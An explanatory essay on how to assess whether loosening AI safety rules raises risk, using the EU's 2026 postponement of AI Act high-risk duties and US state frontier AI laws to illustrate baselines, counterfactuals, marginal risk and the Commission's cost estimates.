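# How to judge whether loosening an AI safety rule raises risk

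## What it means to loosen an AI safety rule, and what counts as more risk

In July 2026 the European Union postponed the duties that its 2024 AI Act places on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts CVs or scores exams. Michael McNamara, one of the two lawmakers who steered the change, had described it in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release as extending certain timelines "while preserving the AI Act's architecture". In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a paper coordinated by the digital rights network EDRi, a coalition of campaign groups including Amnesty International called the same text "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply".

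An AI safety rule is a duty, in law or in a company's own published policy, that exists to keep AI systems from causing harm. Some of these rules cover everyday uses such as hiring software. Others cover only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most are no more than a few years old, and legislators have rewritten several of them before they began to apply. The law firm Cooley observed in April 2026 that many of the AI laws US states passed only a few years earlier had since been significantly changed or delayed. The officials behind such changes usually say that safety will suffer little or not at all. People can check that claim, but not by looking at whether the law's basic structure is still in place.

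### The forms that loosening takes

Loosening an AI safety rule means making any change that requires less of the people or companies the rule binds. It takes at least nine forms, some easier to notice than others.

- Repeal: Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a law that mostly requires companies to give notice. The trade news site's report, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), quotes the privacy group EPIC as saying that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements."
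- Delay: New York put off enforcement of its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, until January 2027, according to the law firm alert Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.
- Exemption: the EU now gives companies with up to 749 employees some of the lighter treatment that it used to reserve for smaller firms.
- Narrower scope: AI features that only assist users or tune a product's performance no longer fall automatically under the EU's high-risk duties, provided that their failure would endanger nobody.
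- Higher threshold: this example is only a request. In November 2025 CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the EU had not raised the amount of computing power that marks out a model as a "systemic risk", Euronews (2025) reported.
- Less reporting: a company that decides for itself that its system is not high-risk must still enter it in a public EU database, but EDRi notes that the entry no longer has to include the company's reasons.
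- Weaker enforcement: the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The amended Act caps them at $1 million.
- A higher level of government overriding a lower one: a US executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws.
- A company relaxing its own commitments: in April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it wrote for itself on dangerous capabilities, and took persuasion off the list of capabilities that the framework tracks.

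Enforcement of a rule can also weaken while its text stays the same. The EU's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. A hiring freeze at the office would loosen the rules without a vote by any legislature, though a shortfall alone does not.

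Overriding a lower rule can loosen or tighten the requirements, depending on what replaces it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that US senators were negotiating in September 2026, which would have displaced state AI laws and also given Washington the power to block unsafe models. For a developer in a state with no AI law, that would be a tightening. A single bill can also loosen some duties while adding others. For example, the EU text that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. It therefore makes more sense to judge each duty separately than to ask whether a whole bill loosens the rules.

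Showing that a change loosens a rule under this definition doesn't settle whether it raises risk. A legislature can drop a duty without affecting anyone's safety, perhaps because nobody was complying with it or because every company would do the same thing without it. It can also put people in danger by cutting inspectors while leaving the text of the rule unchanged.

### Risk, and why a quiet year proves little

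Risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If an accident that would kill 1,000 people has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year, the risk is 10 deaths a year. An accident that kills one person and happens ten times a year carries the same risk. Where several different harms are possible, their risks add up:

risk = (probability of harm 1 × size of harm 1) + (probability of harm 2 × size of harm 2) + …

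Loosening a rule can affect how likely a failure is or how large it is. Dropping a test before release might make a failure more likely. Postponing a limit on how widely a company may deploy a system might make each failure larger without changing the chance of one, since more people would be using the system when it went wrong.

Multiplying a harm's probability by its size gives a single number that does not show whether the harm is likely and small or unlikely and large. Many people would rather accept ten accidents that each kill one person than one accident that kills ten, so an assessment should give the probability and the size separately as well as their product. There is also no agreed way to add up some kinds of harm, such as deaths and the damage done by a CV filter that marks down applicants from one ethnic group.

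The AI Act also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but its term "high-risk" is a legal category. The overview page of the European Commission's *AI Act* lists what belongs in it, including safety components in transport, exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring. A system enters the category mainly because of what people use it for, and no official has to work out a probability first. So when lawmakers move a system out of the category, its risk in the ordinary sense does not change until somebody starts behaving differently.

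Loosening a rule may have raised the risk even if its supporters can say, as they often can, that nothing has gone wrong a year or two later. If a loosening doubles the yearly chance of the accident described earlier from 1 percent to 2 percent, expected deaths rise from 10 a year to 20. The chance of ten years without an accident falls only from 90 percent to 82 percent, so an accident-free decade is likely either way. Someone who began by giving even odds that the risk had doubled should, after such a decade, lower that probability only from 50 percent to 47.

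Opponents of the change can make the same mistake. If the accident happens in the first year, they will blame the change, but such accidents also happen with the rule in place, at a rate of 1 percent a year. The same person should now put the chance that the risk doubled at 67 percent, because the accident was twice as likely if it had, which moves the odds from 1:1 to 2:1. That is a bigger shift than ten quiet years produce, but it is still far from proof.

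Another problem with saying "no harm has happened" is that harm can happen without regulators knowing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and where these had affected the EU. A regulator that has to ask for the count cannot infer much from a lack of reports. Loosening reporting duties makes this worse, because it reduces the number of known harms whatever happens to the actual number.

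### The counterfactual

To claim that a change raised risk is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the change, which is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual. It differs from the situation before the change, which people can observe and often use in its place.

The EU delay shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI inside products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* records that the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those dates, and moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. Comparing late July with late August 2026 shows no loss of protection, because the duties did not apply in either month. Compared with the schedule in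 the 2024 law, however, people affected by stand-alone high-risk systems lost sixteen months of protection from August 2026, and people affected by AI inside products lost twelve months from August 2027. EDRi's phrase "before they even apply" makes sense only under the second comparison, which is the right one because the duties would have taken effect if legislators had done nothing.

It is harder to say how much protection would have arrived with them. The European Parliament justified the postponement by the need to have standards and support measures in place first. If that is right, companies would have faced duties they didn't yet know how to meet, and the delay gave up less protection than it seems to. EDRi replies that the EU should have dealt with unreadiness through timely guidance, well-funded authorities and usable compliance tools, so it compares the delay with a world that has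 all of those. The two sides disagree about the delay in large part because they are comparing it with different things. An assessment has to choose one of these comparisons as its baseline and say openly which one it chose.

Before a rule is changed, people can forecast what will happen with the change and without it. This is an impact assessment, an official estimate of the change's costs, benefits and side effects. In a retrospective review, done after the change, they can observe what happened but must still estimate what would have happened otherwise. Forecasts are less reliable, but they come while the decision is still open. Reviews draw on more facts, but people may be tempted to judge the decision by its results, even though a reckless decision can turn out well by luck and a careful one badly.

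The two also depend on each other. EDRi complains that the Commission provided no robust impact assessment for the EU change. If that is right, whoever reviews the delay in 2028 will have no forecast of its safety effects to compare with the outcome.

### Two ways of being wrong

A government deciding whether to loosen a rule can make two errors. It can keep a useless rule, one that costs money and effort and prevents nothing. Or it can drop a useful one. (Most real rules lie somewhere between useless and useful, so in practice the errors are matters of degree.)

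Keeping a useless rule and dropping a useful one harm different people, which probably affects which error politicians hear about. A company that spends money complying with a pointless rule knows roughly how much it spends. The people a useful rule would have protected seldom find out. Nobody can identify the applicant who would have got the job under the rule, or the attack that a skipped test would have prevented.

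Keeping every rule can also raise risk. Pointless forms take up time that engineers could spend testing models, and a rule that only looks protective can lead the public to believe that someone is handling the problem.

With a given body of evidence, guarding harder against one error means making more of the other, and only better evidence reduces both. A legislature that drops every rule not proven to save lives will lose some good ones, especially rules against rare disasters, for which such proof is hardly ever available, by the arithmetic above. If it instead keeps every rule until someone proves it useless, it will accumulate useless rules. Much of the argument over AI rules is about who should carry the burden of proof, even when people appear to be arguing about facts.

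### The rules that bind frontier developers, as of December 2026

The AI Act regulates frontier developers, which it calls providers of general-purpose AI models, separately from the high-risk systems discussed so far. Since 2 August 2025, those with the most advanced models have had to notify the European Commission and to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" that their models pose. The Commission says that since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to enforce these duties by demanding information or access to a model, requiring a developer to reduce a risk, fining it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or asking it to withdraw the model from the market. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Postponing the high-risk duties does not directly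 affect these rules, as Lawfare pointed out while the postponement was still being negotiated.

In the United States, the states have acted first. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules under it, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought the Act closer to California's. For example, both laws require developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks they find when using their own models internally, as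 Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety bill.

No federal statute overrides these state laws. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November 2026 that the main attempts to override them over the previous year were the December executive order, a White House legislative framework and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed. States have kept legislating, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) described in June.

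Congress may change this. In mid-2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft with a three-year limit on state rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws. Their current bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. These areas make up much of what the California and New York laws cover. On 19 November, however, Trahan called for a federal minimum instead, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. The bill is being rewritten along those lines for the next House, which Democrats will control from January 2027.

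## Setting out what changes and choosing the baseline

Before estimating any risk, an assessor has to identify which duties the change alters and choose what to compare the result with. Neither step requires data on accidents.

### From the text of a rule to harm

A rule prevents harm through a chain of steps. For the EU's duties on software that sorts CVs, the chain looks like this:

1. Legal text: the AI Act lists recruitment software as high-risk.
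2. Required behaviour: the company selling it must, among other things, check its training data for bias and let a person oversee the results.
3. Compliance: some vendors do this properly, some do it badly and some ignore it.
4. Hazard: a filter that nobody checked is more likely to mark down good applicants from one ethnic group.
5. Exposure: employers run a certain number of applications through such filters.
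6. Harm: people lose jobs they would otherwise have got.

The steps multiply together:

harm averted per year = people exposed × share of them whose vendors comply × fall in the probability of harm × size of each harm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that employers put a million applications a year through these filters, and that an unchecked filter wrongly rejects 3 percent of them and a checked one 1 percent. The rule would prevent 20,000 wrongful rejections a year if every vendor complied, but only 8,000 if the vendors that comply handle 40 percent of the applications. Even 8,000 may be too high, because the vendors who ignore the rule quite possibly have the worst filters.

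Once the assessor has marked the link that a change affects, they know which number to find. A delay removes the required behaviour for a while, so the assessor needs to know what vendors would have done under the rule and what they will do without it. Cutting inspectors lowers compliance. Lifting a cap on deployment increases exposure, so the assessor needs the number of users.

Some duties don't reduce the hazard directly. Checking training data makes a filter safer, whereas entering the filter in a public register only tells people that it exists. The entry averts harm only if somebody reads it, notices a problem and gets the vendor to fix it. Suppose companies have wrongly classed 100 systems as harmless, and journalists and regulators catch 30 of them when the register includes the companies' reasons but 10 when it doesn't. Dropping the reasons then leaves 20 more misclassified systems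 in use. If nobody reads the register this year, dropping the reasons does no harm this year, but it may make it harder for researchers to find out later what the other changes did.

### The EU change, duty by duty

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, alters the 2024 Act in several dozen places. These are the changes that matter most for safety:

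| Subject | 2024 Act | After the amendment | What the change touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems (the Act's Annex III) | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 | Required behaviour, mostly on hazards |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products (Annex I) | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 | Required behaviour, mostly on hazards |
| AI literacy of staff | Companies take measures to ensure a sufficient level, as best they can | Companies take measures to support its development | Hazard, through the people who run the system |
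| Register entries for systems that a company itself judges not to be high-risk | Include a summary of its reasons and the countries of sale | Leave out both | Information |
| AI in machinery | The Act's own duties | Machinery law, with AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 | Which law applies |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 | Information |
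| AI tools that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Hazard (a tightening) |

The literacy duty had applied since February 2025, so here legislators lowered a standard that companies already had to meet. The law firm Osborne Clarke's mark-up, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the old wording asked for "a sufficient level of AI literacy" and the new one adds that nobody has to guarantee any specific level. EDRi argues that this leaves staff less able to challenge an AI system's output in work such as allocating welfare or predictive policing. Legislators justify the change in the Regulation's introductory recitals by saying that a stringent duty would not suit every type of company. A company that ran one training video in 2025 can run the same video now,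 so how much was lost depends on what companies did under the old wording, which never defined "sufficient".

EDRi's description of the register is slightly too strong. Companies may leave out their reasons, but they must still name the legal condition they rely on. They must also write down their full assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see it. The people who lose information are therefore mainly those without official powers, such as researchers and campaigners, who can see which exception a company used but not its argument. Authorities lose some information too. If an entry leaves out the countries of sale, a regulator in Portugal can't tell from it that the system is on the Portuguese market.

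Machinery is harder to classify. Legislators took it out of the part of the Act where the high-risk duties apply directly and told the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these must reflect the Act's rules on data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the duties for other products. If the Commission delivers on time, a factory robot's maker will face much the same requirements as it would have under the Act. But the list leaves out Article 26, which sets duties for those who use a high-risk system, such as the factory's owner. EDRi objects more broadly that machinery law deals with product safety and was never designed to address bias or the surveillance of workers.

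The Commission similarly has a new power to switch off some of the Act's duties for AI in other regulated products where sector laws already give equal protection. The Regulation forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection, so in theory using this power does not change the risk. The actual effect will depend on how carefully officials compare the two sets of requirements, which they have until August 2027 to do.

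Two of the changes tighten the law. The bans in the last row of the table took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover tools made to produce the images described there, and general tools that foreseeably and repeatedly produce them because their makers left out reasonable safeguards. Legislators also gave the EU's AI Office powers to inspect premises and impose daily penalties when it supervises applications that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. Those powers could make the remaining duties more effective by improving compliance. They don't help a job applicant in 2027, because the duties that would protect that applicant don't apply yet.

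### Why the delay outlasts its end date

Under Article 111 of the Act, the high-risk duties apply to a system already on sale when the duties start only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, a company that has sold even one unit before that date may go on selling units of the same type and model without meeting the duties, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

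When legislators moved the start date, they moved the cut-off for this exemption with it. Under the 2024 timetable, a CV filter first sold in March 2027 would have had to meet the duties from its first day. Now it will be exempt until its vendor redesigns it, which may be years after December 2027. EDRi points out that this gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline.

As a rough model, suppose that the number of systems in use stays constant and that vendors replace or significantly redesign them at an even pace, so that the whole stock turns over in four years. Under the old timetable, the share of systems subject to the duties would have risen from zero in August 2026 to 100 percent in August 2030. Under the new one, it rises from zero in December 2027 to 100 percent in December 2031. Over the whole period, the delay loses the equivalent of 16 months of complete coverage,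 the same as if the duties had applied to every system at once. But only a sixth of that loss falls before December 2027, when the delay ends. By then, the duties would have covered a third of all systems under the old timetable, but will cover none under the new one. The gap stays at a third until August 2030, then shrinks to zero by the end of 2031.

If the stock turns over in two years instead of four, a third of the loss falls within the delay. Much depends on what authorities treat as a significant change, such as whether retraining a model on new data counts. A rush to sell before the deadline would make the total larger. In any of these cases, measuring the effect of the delay only between August 2026 and December 2027 will miss most of it.

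### Four baselines

At least four baselines are in common use, and they can give very different answers about the same change.

Suppose full compliance with the high-risk duties would avert 100 units of harm a year, actual compliance would avert 40, and companies' voluntary measures alone avert 25. For simplicity, suppose also that the duties would apply to all systems at once. Companies continue their voluntary measures during the delay of 16 months, or one and a third years. The loss is the baseline minus 25, multiplied by one and a third.

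| Baseline | Harm averted per year | Apparent cost of the 16-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, and no precautions either | 0 | −33 units (a gain) |
| Voluntary practice | 25 units | 0 |
| The rule as companies would really obey it | 40 units | 20 units |
| The rule as written | 100 units | 100 units |

Everyone in this example agrees on the facts, but the answers range from a gain of 33 units to a loss of 100, depending on the baseline. Campaigners tend to use the bottom row, since they list the protections in the law and say that people have lost them. A minister who says that nothing got worse after the change is using the second row, because voluntary practice was the situation just before the duties were due to start. The first row shows whether precautions of any kind are worth having, which is no use for judging a delay.

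The third row is the right baseline for judging how a decision affects risk, because it describes what would most probably have happened if legislators had voted the other way. The fourth row is still worth calculating as an upper limit, and because it shows how much protection weak compliance would have lost whether or not anyone changed the law.

Voluntary practice can change, though. A company that expects a duty to take effect in August starts preparing in the spring, and may stop if the date is pushed back. If the delay lowers voluntary practice from 25 units to 20, the loss from the delay, measured against the rule as obeyed, rises from 20 units to about 27.

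Official guidance in the United States points towards the third row. In Circular A-4, OMB (2003), the White House office that reviews federal regulations, tells agencies to compare a proposed rule with their best forecast of the world without it. Both the 2003 Circular and a 2023 draft revision list things that can alter this forecast, including market change, other regulations and the degree of compliance (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). In the 2003 text, OMB treats "no change" in the programme as the usual baseline for an existing rule, and advises agencies to consider several baselines when more than one is reasonable and the choice would noticeably alter the result. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the revised version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 until OMB rescinded it in early 2025 and restored the 2003 text.

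The Circular allows a baseline that could hide a loosening completely. When an agency writes a rule to carry out a law passed by Congress, it can compare the rule with the world before the law or the world after it. The second option, called a post-statutory baseline, lets the agency isolate the effects of its own choices. Suppose Congress barred states from requiring outside audits of frontier AI developers and left an agency to fill in the details. With a post-statutory baseline, the agency would count only the effects of those details. The loss of the state audits would already be part of the baseline, so the agency's analysis would not count it. Congress, state legislatures and companies don't have to follow the Circular.

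The European Commission's equivalent is its Better Regulation toolbox, which sets the baseline as a scenario with no policy change. For the AI Act, that means the 2024 timetable, since the start dates were already law. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission did no separate impact assessment, saying that the amendments were technical. The Commission therefore never had to publish such a scenario for safety.

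Agencies often handle baselines badly even when they must state one. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, scored the analyses behind 72 US rules from 2008 to 2010 and gave their baselines an average of 2.4 out of 5. Four scored zero because the baseline was unclear or missing, and 15 scored one because the agency asserted a baseline without evidence. These scores are old and cover new rules, but a missing baseline does at least as much damage when an agency is deciding whether to remove a rule.

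### Late standards and missing authorities

The strongest argument for the EU delay is that compliance would have fallen far short of what the rule required. Harmonised standards turn a legal duty into technical steps an engineer can follow, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The standards for high-risk AI were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise companies and the bodies meant to certify products. The recitals say that these gaps "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of the duties and threaten to raise costs significantly. Businesses agreed, and some wanted more time. Niestadt reports that two telecoms associations asked for the duties to start a year after the standards were ready, and that a researcher at the think tank CERRE found the longer timetable reasonable.

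In the example, this means that realistic compliance was close to 25 units and far below 100. That is plausible, but the missing standard and the missing authority need to be considered separately. A missing standard doesn't cancel the duty. A careful vendor can still test its training data, at greater cost and without knowing whether the authorities will accept the result. Some vendors would have done more than necessary to be safe, and others would have guessed or withdrawn the product. A missing authority matters more, since nobody can then fine a vendor who does nothing. In a country with no authority, the first year of the rule might have looked much like voluntary practice.

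EDRi proposed support instead of delay. Niestadt's summary of the Commission's consultation shows that small businesses similarly asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. Suppose that such support would have raised compliance to 70 units. Compared with that world, the delay loses 60 units instead of 20. But that world is a rival option rather than a baseline in the usual sense, because it would have required a decision that the EU hadn't made. An assessment should compare both options with the same baseline: the delay loses 20 units, and the support programme gains 40 and costs money. The two camps can then argue about whether the EU could have delivered the support in time, a question on which there is some evidence.

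When a government prepares badly for its own rule, realistic compliance falls, so postponing the rule adds less risk. Officials who do nothing for two years can then truthfully say that a delay adds little risk. Reporting the third and fourth baselines together avoids rewarding this. In the example, 20 of the 100 units come from the delay and the other 80 from poor compliance, which is partly the fault of whoever was late with the standards.

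Timing can also distort the baseline. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, more than eight months before the duties were due. From then on, companies had reason to stop spending on compliance until they knew the outcome. An assessor who estimates realistic compliance by counting the companies that were ready in July 2026 will include part of the proposal's effect in the baseline, and so underestimate the risk added by the delay. It is safer to use a forecast from before November 2025, or a survey asking companies what they had planned before the proposal.

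The 2023 draft of the US Circular told agencies to be careful with compliance costs that companies had incurred before a delay, since postponing a rule can't save money already spent.

Under the Commission's proposal, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were available, and no later than December 2027. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around these, but the change probably made the delay longer, because the duties won't start early if the standards arrive early. Critics of heavy regulation are not satisfied either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only postponed the problem. If the Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive, as Raposo thinks, they will be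 just as excessive in December 2027, and the same argument could then be made for another postponement.

### The drifting baseline

The measured effect of a second postponement would depend on the baseline. If the EU moved the December 2027 date by a year, supporters could say that people lost 12 months of protection. Compared with the date in the 2024 Act, the loss would be 28 months.

The problem grows when risks compound. Suppose a regulator loosens a rule five times, and each change raises the risk by 10 percent from its level just before. Together, the five changes raise the risk by 61 percent (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). If the regulator orders a full assessment only when a single change adds more than 15 percent, it will never order one. If it had compared each change with the original level of risk, the second would have triggered an assessment, because the total increase by then was 21 percent.

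This can happen without anyone planning it. Current law is the correct baseline for deciding whether to take a particular step, while the total increase shows how far policy has moved. A regulator should therefore publish both the increase from each step and the total increase since a fixed starting point, such as the law as first adopted. The EU will need such a starting point. Niestadt describes the omnibus as part of the first step in a simplification programme, to be followed by a "fitness check" of the cumulative impact of all the EU's digital laws. That check should also count losses of protection, which can add up across amendments just as burdens on companies add up across laws.

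The baseline can shift even within one negotiation. The Commission originally proposed to abolish registration for systems that companies judge not to be high-risk, and to replace companies' AI literacy duty with one on the Commission and the member states. Legislators rejected both proposals in favor of the milder changes in the table. The result is stricter than the Commission's proposal but looser than the 2024 Act. EDRi credited the negotiators with stopping the worst of the proposal but kept comparing the result with the Act, which is the consistent choice.

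Risk from AI would also change if the rules stayed the same, because the models change. Suppose that more capable models would double a yearly risk from 10 deaths to 20 under the existing rule, and that loosening the rule would add 10 percent, bringing the total to 22. The more capable models would account for 10 of the 12 added deaths, and the loosening for 2. An assessor who froze the baseline at today's level would attribute only 1 death a year to the loosening. This is one reason to forecast the baseline instead of copying it from last year's figures.

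### Marginal risk

In AI policy, the argument about baselines has mostly been about "marginal risk", the risk that a model's release adds to what would exist anyway. The term became common in 2024 during a debate about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some people wanted governments to restrict these models because criminals could use them to plan attacks. Others replied that a fair test compares an open model with the closed models and search engines that criminals can already use. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, took this approach in its July 2024 report on open weights. It advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict the models for the time being. That advice concerned 2024 models, which were much less capable than today's.

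This reasoning is sound for judging one release, but it has a weakness when several developers use it at once. Suppose that the chance of a serious attack in a given year is 1 percent with no dangerous open model available, 2 percent with one and 2.1 percent with two. Two developers each expect the other to release, calculate that their own release would add only 0.1 percentage points, and go ahead. Their estimates add up to 0.2 points, but the two releases together added 1.1. Neither developer made an arithmetic mistake, but because each included the other's release in its baseline, most of the added risk appeared in neither assessment. The same would happen if two states each weakened a rule because the other was about to.

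Some companies have written this reasoning into their safety policies. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a comparable footnote, which allowed weaker safeguards in such a case because the extra risk from Anthropic's model would be small. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Companies revise these policies often, so an assessor should check whether such a clause is still in the current version.

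The conditions give some protection. If two companies both promise to remain more protective than the rival that triggered the clause, they can't push each other's safeguards down step by step, because neither would ever fall below the other. But if a third developer releases a model with hardly any safeguards, both companies could lower theirs a long way and still keep the promise. The condition on overall risk ought to prevent this, but whether it does depends on the baseline. Almost any adjustment will seem to add little risk compared with a world where the third developer's model is already out, though the same adjustment could be large compared with the company's own earlier safeguards. An assessor who meets such a clause should ask for the added risk against each baseline, and for the total risk if every developer with a similar clause used it.

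## Estimating the added risk before the change

Once an assessor has listed the altered duties and chosen a baseline, they can try to put a number on the added risk. The formula adapts the one for risk, using the change in each harm's probability and subtracting any harm that the rule itself was causing:

added expected harm = (change in probability of harm 1 × size of harm 1) + (change in probability of harm 2 × size of harm 2) + … − harm the rule itself caused

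Suppose a state is considering repealing a rule that requires an outside auditor to test medical-advice software before every update. (The numbers here are invented.) Its analysts expect the repeal to raise the yearly chance of a failure that kills 1,000 people from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, which adds 5 expected deaths a year. They also expect the yearly chance of a failure that kills 10 people to rise from 20 percent to 30 percent, which adds 1 more. But the audit delays each update by two months, and the mistakes those updates would fix kill 2 people a year during the delays. The repeal would prevent those 2 deaths, so overall it would add 4 expected deaths a year.

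The last term covers only harm to people. The auditor's fee belongs with the savings, which the state will weigh against the 4 deaths. The term is easy to inflate because almost every rule slows something down. An analyst who claims that a rule does harm should say whom it hurts and how often, as they would for any other harm.

The formula works only if loosening the rule doesn't change the size of each harm. Lifting a limit on deployment can make a failure larger without making it more likely, and the formula would then give an added harm of zero. In such cases the assessor has to multiply probability by size with the rule and without it, then take the difference.

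### The Commission's sums for the EU change

The European Commission didn't fill in this formula when it proposed to delay and trim the AI Act's duties. In the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), officials estimated savings of about €297 million to €433 million a year, made up as follows:

| Proposed change | Yearly saving | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk duties | €68–204 million | 34% of €200–600 million |
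| End companies' duty to ensure AI literacy | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies × €1,000 |
| Lighter paperwork for mid-sized companies | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies × €2,000 |
| End registration of systems judged not to be high-risk | €148,500 | 1,485 companies × €100 |
| Move some supervision to the EU's AI Office | €3.7 million | 62 fewer officials |

The largest item comes from a change that legislators rejected as proposed, keeping a weaker literacy duty on companies instead. It also depends on the Commission's guess that the duty costs companies an average of €1,000 extra a year. About a third of the companies it surveyed put that cost at up to €10,000, but the Commission reasoned that smaller companies would pay far less and that many would train their staff anyway. If the true average were €500, the total would fall by more than €100 million.

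The Commission based its estimate of the saving from the delay on its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, which put the cost of the high-risk duties at €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. Those figures assumed that harmonised standards were available. Without them, companies would pay more. To estimate how much more, the Commission surveyed companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary pledge to apply parts of the Act early. Of those that answered, 20 percent expected their costs to rise by more than 80 percent, 13.33 percent expected a rise of 50 to 80 percent, and 26.67 percent expected 20 to 50 percent. The rest gave no estimate. The Commission calculated an average increase of 34 percent from these answers and applied it to the €200–600 million total, which gave a saving of €68–204 million.

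It did not explain how it got the average, but the figure is easy to reconstruct. Take 80 for the first group and the midpoint of the range for the other two:

0.20 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 = 16 + 8.7 + 9.3 = 34

The weights in this sum add up to 60 percent because the other 40 percent of companies gave no estimate. The 34 percent average counts those companies as expecting no increase. Leaving them out gives an average of about 57 percent and a saving of €113–340 million a year. The apparent error therefore weakened the Commission's case for the delay.

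The survey was also small. The Commission received 44 replies, and companies could choose which sections to answer. The percentages reported for this question are possible only with 15 or 30 respondents, so the estimate behind a saving of up to €204 million a year came from nine companies, or at most 18.

The Commission discussed safety in one paragraph, without figures. It argued that the amendments would not change the Act's scope or substantive requirements, and so were "not expected to modify this impact". But a requirement that doesn't apply for sixteen months prevents no harm during those months, even if its wording stays the same. The Commission accepted this reasoning in the next paragraph, conceding that the delay could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights. It judged the postponement proportionate because applying the duties on time might have been unworkable or extremely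 expensive.

Officials estimated the savings from moving supervision to the AI Office by comparing it with what would happen without the move. They calculated that member states would need at least 117 staff, against 55 at EU level, and multiplied the difference by an hourly wage. They made no similar estimate, even a rough one, of the added risk to the people whom the high-risk duties would have protected.

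### The missing impact assessment

The Commission prepared a staff document instead of an impact assessment. It called the changes technical and argued that they were "not prone to multiple policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared".

Niestadt notes that the Commission's own toolbox calls for an assessment when a proposal is likely to have a major impact or when there is a choice between policy options. There was a choice of timetable, since the Commission, legislators and campaigners each wanted a different one. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a critique from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, adds that the Commission could at least have compared its proposal with leaving the law alone. The Centre calls the staff document a cost-savings analysis rather than a cost-benefit analysis. Its clearest example is the register,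 where the Commission counted €148,500 a year in saved paperwork but not the extra work for authorities trying to find misclassified systems.

In the Commission's defence, a full impact assessment might have made the amending law miss the first deadline, which it only just met. But a rough estimate of the harm would have taken no longer than the rough estimate of the savings.

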